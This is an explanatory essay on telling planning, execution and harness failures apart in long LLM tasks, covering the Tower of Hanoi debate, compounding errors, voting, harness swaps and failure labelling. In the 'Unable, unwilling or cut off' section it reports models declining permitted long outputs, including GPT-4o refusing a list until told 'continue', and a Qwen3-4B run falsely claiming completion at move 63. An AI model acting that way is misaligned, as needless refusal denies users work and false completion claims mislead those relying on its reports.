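*The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025 by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, describes an experiment in which supplying the plan seemed to make no difference. The experiment tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on puzzles of varying size. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks the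 shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

The models had to list every move, and a single illegal move failed the run. They did well on small Tower of Hanoi puzzles, but their accuracy started to drop at seven or eight disks and soon fell to almost zero. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. When Shojaee and colleagues put a solution algorithm in the prompt, the models failed at about the same size as before. The researchers concluded that the models have trouble both finding a solution and following logical steps.

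*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that Lawsen credits mostly to the model Claude Opus, makes three main objections. First, a long list of moves may not fit in the model's output. At about ten tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per move, the solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and the solution for 13 takes 82,000, while the limit for most of the models was 64,000. Second, some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and their agents have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three, yet the models were graded as failing when they didn't solve these cases. Third, when Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, nearly all the programs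 were correct.

Shojaee and colleagues' revised paper leaves out Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and river crossings with six or more pairs, while Lawsen concedes that the models fail well before they reach the output limit and that he ran too few trials for firm statistics. An eight-disk solution takes only about 2,600 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move usually comes around move 40 or 50 of the 255 that eight disks require. A limit on output length can't explain errors that early.

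The programs show that the models know how to solve the puzzle, but not that they could have worked out the solution themselves. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, and Shojaee and colleagues point out that its solution is probably in the training data. The source of the knowledge hardly matters for diagnosis, though, because a model that can write the correct procedure but makes a mistake at move 40 of carrying it out has not failed for lack of a plan.

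The evidence from supplying the algorithm is also weaker than it looks, because only the Hanoi half of the experiment tests execution. The Hanoi algorithm determines every move, although the model has to keep track of many nested steps to use it. The other puzzle was Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers on a line swap sides by sliding and jumping. The algorithm supplied for it was to try each possible move and back up when stuck. This is a search, so the model still had to find the plan itself.

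### Unable, unwilling or cut off

Lawsen also argued that some models choose not to write out thousands of moves. He cites a replication in which a model wrote that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". Goedecke's blog post *The refusal problem in large language models*, from the same summer, gives a simpler example. GPT-4o would not list the number of letters in the French name of every number up to 1,000, but it produced the whole list in blocks of twenty if the user kept replying "continue". Since "continue" gives no help with the task, the model must have been able to do it.

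The same test works for the Tower of Hanoi. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position it had reached. No single answer was long enough to be tedious or to hit a length limit. The model still began to struggle at about eight disks, so neither unwillingness nor lack of room explains all of that model's failures. Each size had only ten trials, so the exact point of failure is uncertain.

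They also repeated the river crossing test using only solvable puzzles. Gemini handled 100 pairs with a boat that holds four, which takes up to 200 moves. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where far fewer sequences of crossings work. The models tested by Shojaee and colleagues had usually failed with just three pairs and a boat that holds two, which gave Gemini little trouble. Their failures therefore don't show a limit that all such models share.

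The run record often shows whether a model made an error or stopped early. An error appears as an illegal move partway through the list of moves, while a model that declined to go on leaves a series of legal moves that breaks off or trails away. One run can contain both. In a case from *BeyondBench* (2025), a small model, Qwen3-4B, solved a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle correctly up to move 22 and then put a large disk on a smaller one. It wrote illegal moves for a while, then wrote at move 63 that all the disks had arrived, although the puzzle takes 127 moves.

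A harness can also cut a model off before it acts. *TeamBench* (2026), a test of teams of agents, allows 8,192 tokens of output per turn. Some small reasoning models used them all on reasoning before making a tool call, and the benchmark counted these runs as failures. An evaluator should raise the limit and rerun the test before concluding that such a model can't do the task.

### How small slips look like a collapse

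Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake. It completes *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. At 99.9% accuracy per step, it gets through 1,000 steps 37% of the time. For the Tower of Hanoi, this gives:

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
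| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 2% |

The model in the third column solves most five-disk puzzles but almost no eight-disk ones, even though its accuracy on each move stays the same. The fall is steep because each added disk roughly squares the success rate. On a graph, this would look like a sudden loss of ability.

Turning the formula around gives the number of steps that a model can complete with a chosen success rate *s*:

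*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, it can complete about 693 steps with the same chance of success, and at 99.99%, about 6,931. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this calculation to argue that tests of single steps hide progress. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% is barely visible on a short test, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

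Slips could produce a collapse, but the arithmetic doesn't establish that they did in Apple's experiment. One result that fits is that with ten disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 100, as expected from a slip rate of about 1%. But at that rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet should have failed about a quarter of the five-disk puzzles, and it solved nearly all of them. The models apparently made more slips per move on larger puzzles, even near the beginning. So something besides the number of moves made the larger puzzles harder, and the shorter reasoning that Shojaee and colleagues observed may be part of the reason.

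Shojaee and colleagues also found it odd that a model could fail before move 50 with 12 disks but get past move 100 with 10. Single runs can differ this much by chance. If a model has a constant 1% chance of error on each move, about 40% of runs go wrong within 50 moves and 37% get past 100. The difference would need explaining only if the averages over many runs were that far apart.

DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed, and slightly earlier, when it was made to always choose its most likely next word, so random word choice was not the cause. But a model without any randomness can still be wrong in one position out of a hundred, and those errors add up just as random errors do.

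### Long tasks with the plan supplied

Several experiments have tested the assumption of a constant slip rate by giving models the plan and measuring how well they carry it out. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model was therefore given both the plan (the words) and all the knowledge it needed (the list), and only had to look up and add.

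Nearly all the models got the first turn right. When they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the ordinary-sized models, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start because of the long text. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong totals. Seeing its own apparent mistakes made the model more likely to make new ones, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models were just as susceptible, but Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

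When models were allowed to reason, the number of additions they could do in one go varied greatly. These are the longest tasks that the leading models of 2025 got right at least 80% of the time. The last column gives the accuracy per step needed for this result if errors were independent and equally likely at each step.

| Model | Steps | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
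| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5 managed 18 times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro, although their accuracy per step differed by less than 0.2 points. An evaluator who saw only the results of a 1,000-step task might conclude that only one of the models could reason.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that such failures occur in execution and that people should not mistake them for an inability to reason. They are right that the models had not failed at planning. But Shojaee and colleagues count carrying out logical steps consistently as part of reasoning, and on that definition the same results show a weakness in reasoning. The two groups agree more about what the models did than their papers' titles suggest.

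### Voting as a test for random slips

If slips are random, repeating each step and taking a vote should remove them. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied this to a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system calls a model separately for each move and repeats the call until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. It also discards badly formatted answers, because they are more likely to contain a wrong move. It completed the puzzle without an error, using fairly small models that don't write out long reasoning.

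If the correct answer has probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote picks the correct one with probability

*pᵏ* / [*pᵏ* + (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*]

With *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 3, the vote picks the wrong answer about once in a million steps. But if the model is usually wrong on a step, voting makes it wrong more often. With *p* = 0.4, the answer that gets a three-vote lead is right only 23% of the time.

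Voting therefore helps distinguish random slips from steps the model consistently gets wrong. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found both patterns when the prompt included the best strategy. On the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's errors were spread evenly and stayed at or below 8% per move for up to 12 disks. On Checker Jumping, it made almost no errors on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few. GPT-5.2, a newer model, showed the same pattern on larger boards, and different models mostly had trouble with different moves.

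Voting helps less when errors are spread unevenly across moves. On puzzles with 11 checkers on each side, which take 143 moves, o4-mini solved 14% when it made one call per move. If its errors had been spread evenly, it would have slipped on about 1.4% of moves, and voting until one answer led by three votes would have raised success above 99%. Voting raised it to only 76%, and with 12 checkers on each side, success with voting was just 16%.

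Even so, the model had some ability to make the hard moves. When Pushkin and Abbé had it predict eight moves ahead wherever its votes disagreed, success rose to 100% with 11 checkers and 56% with 12. Seeing where a move led apparently helped the model notice that the move was wrong. Making a separate call for every move had prevented slips from building up over a long text, but it had also removed context that the model could use to correct itself.

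An evaluator who has the plan and can check each step should plot the error rate by step. A low, even rate suggests random slips, while a rate that rises during the run suggests that the growing history or the model's own earlier mistakes are causing errors. If errors cluster on a few steps, the evaluator should examine what those steps require, because the model may well be reasoning badly about them.

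Curves of accuracy against procedure length have to be plotted separately for each model. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models written arithmetic procedures to follow. Average accuracy was 63% on procedures of five steps and 20% on procedures of 95. A single model with the same chance of error at every step that got 63% of the short procedures right would complete the long ones about once in 7,000 attempts. The 20% average is much higher because it combines strong models with ones that failed almost everything, whatever the length. Many failures came from giving no answer in the required format or answering before finishing the steps, rather than from wrong arithmetic. Accuracy also fell by about 24 points when a step could refer to results from up to seven steps earlier rather than only the latest ones, so keeping track of earlier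 results was a large part of the difficulty.

Real procedures are rarely such neat lists. *Tasks over Application Manuals* (2026) tests whether models can follow professional manuals whose steps are spread across several documents that refer to one another. The procedure is fixed in advance, as in the airline's rulebook, but the model has to put it together before carrying it out. A failure on this test could come from putting the procedure together or from carrying it out.

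Newer models can work for much longer but still often fail at long tasks. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), 15 recent models worked on 77 long tasks in a computer terminal. The best, GPT-6 Astra, completed 37. Many failed runs kept making progress for a long time, which suggests that sustaining the work was part of the problem. But these tasks test planning and execution together, so the score doesn't show which one caused a failure.

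*ExeWorldBench* (2026), in which models write code that simulates chains of physical events, has a similar limit. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high on 13-stage chains as on short ones. Its score fell much less when it ran in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding harness, so even a steep decline with length can depend on the software around the model.

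## Separating the model from its harness

The tests of perception and execution change what the model reads or what it has to do, but the model still works through the harness. If the harness drops an earlier observation or ends the run too soon, a corrected screenshot or a supplied plan won't reveal the fault. An evaluator can measure how much a score depends on the harness by running the same model on the same tasks with a different harness. The result is easy to misread because scores also change between repeated runs of the same setup.

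### What a swap changes

In the *MedicalHarness* formalism of Wang and colleagues, a harness consists of three procedures: *C* builds the model's context, *U* carries out its actions and updates the state, and *T* ends the run. Each can cause a failure that looks like the model's. If *C* leaves out a fact, the result is an access failure. If *U* sends a call to the wrong tool, the result is an execution failure. If *T* ends the run too early, the grader marks unfinished work as a failure. Model and harness failures are harder to separate when *U* uses the same model to summarise old history, because a bad summary is the model's mistake on a task that comes from the harness.

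In a fair harness swap, the evaluator keeps the same tasks, model version, serving software, context window and time limit. Each harness keeps its own prompts, tool formats, retry rules and output limits, since these are part of what the swap tests.

### Dividing up the score

Wang and colleagues run every model under every harness several times and write each run's average score as a sum:

score = *μ* + *α*(model) + *β*(harness) + *γ*(model, harness) + *ε*(run)

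Here *μ* is the average over all runs, *α* is how far a model's average lies from *μ*, and *β* is how far a harness's average lies from *μ*. The interaction *γ* is how much better or worse a model and harness do together than their two averages predict, and *ε* is the difference between one run's result and the average for its model-harness pair.

An experiment by Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, is small enough to work through. They ran three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice under each of three harnesses. The minimal harness had no retries and did not compress its history. The improved one had both, and the full one also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

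| | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

GLM-5.1 is almost exactly average, and the full harness is 5.1 points above average, so the pair should score about 63.2. It scored 65.5, and the extra 2.3 points are the interaction between the model and the harness.

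To find each kind of deviation's share of the variation, square the deviations, add up the squares over all the cells, and divide by the total for all kinds. Among these nine averages, the harness accounts for 88% of the variation, the model for 3% and the interaction for 9%. *MedicalHarness* crossed five models with five harnesses and ran each pair three times on 107 tasks. In its results, the model accounts for 58%, the harness for 12%, the interaction for 12% and variation between reruns for 18%.

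The *MedicalHarness* figures are averages over four quite different kinds of task. When agents had to find facts in long patient histories, the harness and its interaction with the model together accounted for 40% of the variation. On workflows with clinical data, where success was rare, differences between reruns accounted for 40%, slightly more than the choice of model (36%).

### Reruns as the yardstick

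A difference between two harnesses means little unless the evaluator knows how much two runs of the same harness differ. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) compared these two differences using seven models and three coding harnesses, Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. They used the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified and, for four of the models, most of the remaining tasks.

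The study counted flips, meaning tasks that an agent passes in one run and fails in another. On the hard tasks, repeating a run flipped 13% of outcomes at the median, swapping the harness also flipped 13%, and swapping the model flipped 26%. After a harness swap, a model edited nearly the same files as it did in a plain rerun, whereas a different model more often edited different files.

If a harness suited certain tasks, it should outperform the other harness on them again in a second round of runs. Liu and Han looked at tasks where two harnesses got different results in both rounds. The same harness did better both times on five tasks, and the better harness changed on seven, which is about what chance would produce.

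The flip rate also shows how large a difference has to be before it means anything. If flips are independent and equally likely in either direction, the difference between two identical runs has a standard deviation of about

√(*f* / *N*)

where *f* is the flip rate and *N* is the number of tasks. With a flip rate of 13% and 45 tasks, that is 5.4 points, so gaps of several points will often appear between identical agents. Liu and Han calculate that a test on 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five.

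Even a large test can mislead if the evaluator runs it only once. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 445 tasks, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first round. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. An evaluator who had only the second round would have reported a harness effect, but over both rounds the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

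Evaluators can separate the effects of the model and the harness by running every combination of at least two models and two harnesses on the same tasks, then repeating each combination unchanged. A difference between harnesses is credible if it is clearly larger than the differences between repeated runs, and it generalizes beyond one model only if it appears with more than one.

### Why the studies disagree

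Published comparisons differ widely on whether the model or the harness matters more. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models on 54 benchmarks. After they adjusted for each benchmark's difficulty, the range across models was 45.1 points, 5.2 times the 8.7-point range across harnesses. These figures come from the whole collection, not from Harbor-Index, the 82 hard tasks they selected from it.

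*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the harness and the model had nearly equal effects on scores on the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Scores differed by up to 19.4 points between harnesses with the same model, and by 22.8 points between Claude models in the same harness. Zhang and colleagues found that variance across harnesses was 7.8 times the variance across models, the reverse of what Shi and colleagues found.

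| Comparison | Models | Harnesses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Eight, from small to leading | Terminus-2 and each developer's own | Model range 5.2 times harness range |
| Hu and colleagues, leaderboard | Claude models | Those that entrants submitted | 22.8 points across models, 19.4 across harnesses |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three of similar strength | Three built to differ | Harness variance 7.8 times model variance |
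| Liu and Han | Seven | Three finished products | Harness swap flips as many tasks as a rerun |

The results differ mostly because the studies compared different things. Shi and colleagues included models as far apart as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-nano, but tested them only in working harnesses. Zhang and colleagues chose models because they were close together on a leaderboard, and built harnesses that ranged from bare to elaborate. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to long tasks and models of similar strength, so the two results don't contradict each other. A ratio of this kind depends on which models and harnesses are tested.

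*MedicalHarness* shows that whether the harness or the model appears to matter more can depend on which models are compared. On the patient-history tasks, variance across harnesses was 0.64 times the variance across models when Wang and colleagues included all five models, but 1.45 times when they included only their three main models. The tasks and harnesses were the same in both comparisons.

Some of the reversals that Zhang and colleagues report may be noise. The order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between harnesses, but three of those reversals depend on a lead of half a point, which is one success in 200 attempts. If reruns flip 13% of tasks here too, the difference between two models has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points even with two runs each. The harness effect of 8.5 to 13 points is much too large for such noise to explain.

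In Liu and Han's tests, mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line and cannot compress history, did as well as Claude Code. Averaged over four models on the larger task set, the two differed by 0.2 points. This makes the bare harness's poor results in Zhang and colleagues' tests harder to explain. One possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues stopped every run after 50 steps, which would penalise a harness that wastes steps. On Liu and Han's hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code.

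The adapter, the code that connects a harness to a benchmark, can affect scores more than either of them. Claw-SWE-Bench, another comparison, found a spread of 27.4 points across five harnesses with one model. But Liu and Han point out that one of those harnesses scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. A poor adapter is a fault in the test, and an evaluator should fix it before comparing results.

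### Finishing the task and getting it right

A harness can raise a score without improving the model's reasoning. On the calculation and patient-history tasks in *MedicalHarness*, the share of runs that ended with an answer differed by up to 54 points between harnesses for the same model. On questions that every harness answered, scores differed by only 2 to 6 points in eight of ten comparisons. Those questions may have been easier than the rest, but this still suggests that most of the difference between harnesses came from runs that never delivered an answer. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B hit the one-hour limit in 50 of 96 calculation runs under the ZeroClaw harness, while under Codex and Claude Code it usually produced something the grader could score. Evaluators should therefore report the share of runs that end with an answer alongside the score.

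The evaluator can switch off one mechanism at a time to find out which part of a harness is responsible. Wang and colleagues built a simple harness for this purpose. When they removed the summaries of older history, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B ran out of space in its context window in 67 of 72 browser runs, and its success rate fell by 39 points. When they removed the planning tool, GPT-OSS-120B typically gave up on browser tasks after 63 turns instead of about 176, and its success rate fell by 18 points. Removing the planning tool didn't change Qwen's success rate on the same tasks.

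Hu and colleagues found that adding history compression to mini-SWE-agent lowered scores by 4 to 5 points on ProgramBench, where agents write whole programs from scratch. Wang and colleagues' result probably differed because their setup made compression necessary. They had set a tight limit on the model's input so that the summaries would be used. In the ordinary harnesses, which had more room, summarising happened in only 2–5% of runs. Hu and colleagues allowed far more text, and their compression also cut long tool outputs to short previews, so it could remove details the agent still needed.

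### Whether better models need less help

Several results suggest that the harness matters less as models improve. Hu and colleagues report that on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, the OpenHands harness beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet. Part of the drop is because a stronger model leaves fewer failures to fix, but the share of failures that OpenHands eliminated also fell, from about 29% with the older model to 16% with the newer one.

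*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models under seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks. Models with higher average scores varied less from one harness to another (a rank correlation of −0.76). The rate of full completion, where a model meets every requirement of a task, was less stable and varied by 9 points even for the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The pattern doesn't hold for every model or task. In Hu and colleagues' own experiments on bug fixing, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. But among DeepSeek models, OpenCode helped the weakest very little, the middle ones more, and the strongest hardly at all. These comparisons used 300 tasks, so variation between runs could account for much of the narrowing among the Qwen models. On ProgramBench and another set of open-ended tasks, only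 the stronger models consistently benefited from the more complex harness. Hu and colleagues suggest that strong models no longer need help with the familiar routine of bug fixing, while open-ended work gives them more use for extra tools.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the same model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one called the Provider Adapter. Testing with the Provider Adapter also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

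According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness carries forward notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning state between requests and condenses long conversations, so that the model can build on earlier work. Outside readers cannot see the preserved reasoning.

The two scores measure different things, and news reports mixed them up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the standard harness. Of the 92-point gap, 55 points separate the two models in the standard harness and 37 come from changing Astra's harness.

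OpenAI had seen a similar effect with the older model, Sol, whose score tripled when its harness kept earlier reasoning and condensed the conversation (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). If the 7.8% also tripled, Sol would gain about 16 points, compared with Astra's 37. The better harness would then have helped Astra more in points but less as a ratio, since Astra's score rose by a factor of only 1.6. Whether harness gains appear to grow or shrink with ability can therefore depend on the measure.

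Astra's result with the adapter shows that it can work out the rules of nearly all these games, so 62.7% is not its limit. Its failures in the standard harness have at least three possible explanations. It may have lacked access to earlier observations, which would be a limitation of the harness. It may have been able to save what mattered but written poor notes. Or it may have had good notes and reasoned badly from them.

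Lack of reasoning effort is an unlikely explanation. According to TNW, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its score at maximum effort in the standard harness. With effort set to none, there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so the benefit probably came from preserving the rest of the conversation, including what the model had seen and done. This favours the first two explanations, though the model may have done some reasoning in its visible output.

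An evaluator could separate the explanations by adding one thing at a time to the standard harness:

| Addition | What a large rise would suggest |
|---|---|
| A complete log of earlier observations and actions | The model lacked facts that its notes had not preserved |
| Its own earlier reasoning, without the log | It had lost its conclusions and could not easily rebuild them |
| Notes that a careful person writes from the same observations | It had been taking poor notes |

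The person writing the notes must not know how the game turns out, because notes from a completed game would give away the rules and do the reasoning for the model. If the log helps but the careful notes don't, the note system is probably losing something important, and the model did not cause the gap. If neither helps, the evaluator should check whether the model acted against facts in its notes, which would point to bad reasoning. Each condition needs several runs.

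All of this assumes that the model, not the harness, plays the games. Strands Agents reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in the harness it develops, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. A harness can also raise a score by doing part of the task itself, for example with a search procedure suited to such games, so an evaluator would have to inspect the harness's code before crediting the model. For systems with several parts, evaluators also have to decide whether to count a model and its memory as one agent.

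### Faults that need both sides

Some failures disappear if the evaluator changes either the model or the harness. They occur when a particular kind of response from the model makes the harness behave abnormally. Bug reports for coding agents such as Codex and Gemini CLI include many such failures. These failures often produce no error message, and they are hard to reproduce because the model may respond differently the next time.

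Liu and Han traced one such case in their experiment. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger task set, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses. Qwen's responses sometimes exceeded the output limit. When that happened, Claude Code prompted it to continue, but OpenCode did not. 34 OpenCode runs ended this way, and 33 of them failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit on the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, though the increase could be due to chance. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points, so it isn't worse in every setting.

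Interaction terms can show an evaluator which model-harness pairs to inspect. In *Harness-Bench*, Qwen3.8-27B averaged 52.8 and a harness called Goose averaged 62.5, against 65.0 overall. If the model and harness effects simply added, the pair would have scored about 50, but it scored 25.9. Yao and colleagues inspected 261 of the pair's runs and found that Qwen kept calling file-reading tools that Goose doesn't offer. Other models read the same files through Goose's command line. These calls affected only 33 tasks, so they can explain at most about a third of the 39-point gap between Qwen's scores with Goose and with its best harness. In other runs, Qwen made the key decisions but kept reconsidering the details and never wrote a plan.

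A tool-search feature in *MedicalHarness* caused a similar mismatch. The model had to search for a tool and then call it through a general command. In 95 of 96 calculation runs, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B found a tool and called it directly by name, which the harness rejected. The model eventually did as well as before, but used three times as many tokens. Letting the model directly call any tool it has found would remove the problem without changing the model.

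The most misleading faults look like bad memory. Yao and colleagues found that in 38 of 237 runs of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the harness Nanobot, a notice about condensed history replaced a tool's result before the model had seen it. In one run, the harness kept much of the model's old reasoning but removed recent results, and the model repeatedly read small pieces of the source files. Someone who read only the model's messages might conclude that it was forgetful, but the log of what it received shows an access failure.

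Testing the model and the harness separately can miss these faults. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Doc2Harness*, test harnesses with a script of fixed responses in place of a real model. They also check that the feature under test ran. Otherwise, a harness with a broken file-reading tool would pass a test of whether it stops the model from reading files outside its workspace. A script makes harness faults easy to reproduce, but it contains only the responses its author thought of. An evaluator who suspects a combined fault can put the real model's recorded responses into the script. If the failure recurs, the evaluator can change the responses and the harness code one at a time to see which changes prevent it.

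When changing either the model or the harness fixes a failure, blaming one of them is partly a matter of convention. Users often ask for a safeguard in the harness, while its developers may blame the model. A diagnosis is more useful if it records the model and harness, the response that triggered the fault, and both possible repairs. The failure then counts against that combination, and the evaluator needs to run the model under another harness before treating the failure as evidence about the model's reasoning.

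## Labelling failed runs

Substitution tests and harness swaps measure how much a kind of failure contributes across many runs. To find out why particular runs failed, evaluators read the run records and label each failure with a cause. They should decide on the labelling rules before they start, have people apply them independently, and hand the labelling to a model only once those people agree.

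### Categories and decision rules

Categories drawn up in advance tend to miss some failures, so it's better to start by reading failed runs. Barke and colleagues built the AgentRx scheme this way. Their annotators read each run step by step and wrote a short description of every failure. They grouped similar descriptions into categories and refined the definitions until new runs revealed no new kinds of failure. Then they froze the definitions and relabelled the earlier runs.

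People can read the same definition differently, so it helps to break each category into a few yes-or-no questions. Barke and colleagues wrote such questions for the model that judged the runs, but people could use them too. For an invalid tool call, the questions are whether the agent attempted a call with concrete arguments and whether the tool reported an error in them. Two more questions exclude broken connections and blocked websites, which have their own categories.

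For access, perception, reasoning and execution failures, an annotator could ask four questions in order and stop at the first one that reveals a fault:

1. Did the model's context contain the information it needed, in its true and current state? If not, this is an access failure.
2. Did the model take that information to be something other than what its context contained? If so, this is a perception failure.
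3. Did the information, as the model read it, support its choice? If not, this is a reasoning failure.
4. Did the call that the software carried out match that choice? If not, this is an execution failure.

The first question requires a log of the environment's true state, and the second often has no clear answer in the run record. The scheme therefore needs an "undetermined" label. Without it, annotators will probably count a run as a reasoning failure whenever they can't find a misreading.

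### Runs with several errors

Long runs often contain more than one error. In 44 failed runs of Magentic-One, a multi-agent system for web and file tasks, Barke and colleagues found 295 failures, an average of 6.7 per run. Their annotators marked every failure, then worked backward from the end of the run to find the earliest one the agent did not recover from.

In one run, a browsing agent couldn't download a PDF, so the coordinating agent gave the job to a file-reading agent. That agent looked for the paper in a location that didn't exist, and the run never recovered. Annotators of an earlier dataset, Who&When, had blamed the browsing problem. The two groups of annotators chose the same step in only 16 of the 44 runs, probably in large part because they were following different rules. According to *Diagnosing with Insights*, the Who&When annotators typically marked the first step with a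 potential mistake.

The rule can also change which cause a run is assigned. Suppose the airline agent misreads the mother's fare as flexible, corrects itself when the customer mentions basic economy, and then cancels because she pleads. The run is a perception failure if the annotator labels the earliest error, but a reasoning failure if they label the earliest unrecovered error. *Diagnosing with Insights* instead picks the failure whose later effects best explain the bad result. Recording every error and marking one as the main cause lets readers apply a different rule later. Without replaying the run with that error corrected, an annotator can still only guess whether the correction would have saved it.

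Annotators also have to agree on what counts as a step. In *AgentAtlas*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) asked eight models to find the critical step in short synthetic runs. The models named the exact step only 9–15% of the time but came within one step 77–94% of the time. Mazaheri and Mazaheri suspect that the near misses come from differences in how steps are numbered, or in whether a tool call and its result count as one step.

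### Labelling independently

At least two people should label the same runs without seeing each other's answers. In *CUADebug* (2026), which covers computer-use agents, annotators first confirmed how the run had failed, then traced backward to the earliest mistake that led to the failure. They recorded the step, the most specific label available, the evidence, what the agent should have done, and how confident they were. Before resolving disagreements, they agreed on the exact step in 85.8% of cases and on the broad category in 94.6%.

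Having a model draft the labels saves time but makes agreement between reviewers harder to interpret. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for coding runs, and two people independently reviewed and finalised them. Their agreement was high, but because both started from the same draft, some of that agreement may have come from errors that neither noticed.

A third annotator or a majority vote can settle the remaining disputes, but evaluators should keep the original labels and calculate agreement from those. They should also keep the disputed runs. On a set of long, code-heavy runs, *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) kept only the 86 in which at least two of three annotators chose the same critical step, and calculated agreement on those. Its agreement figure is therefore weak evidence of how well people agree on difficult runs.

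### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Suppose annotators A and B each label 100 failed runs as perception or reasoning failures:

| | B: perception | B: reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: perception | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| A: reasoning | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 80 runs, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. If each assigned labels at random in the same proportions, both would say "perception" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of runs and "reasoning" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. Chance agreement is therefore 58%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining 42% they achieved:

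κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 would mean that they agreed no more often than chance predicts. With only 100 runs, the 95% interval for this kappa runs from about 0.34 to 0.71.

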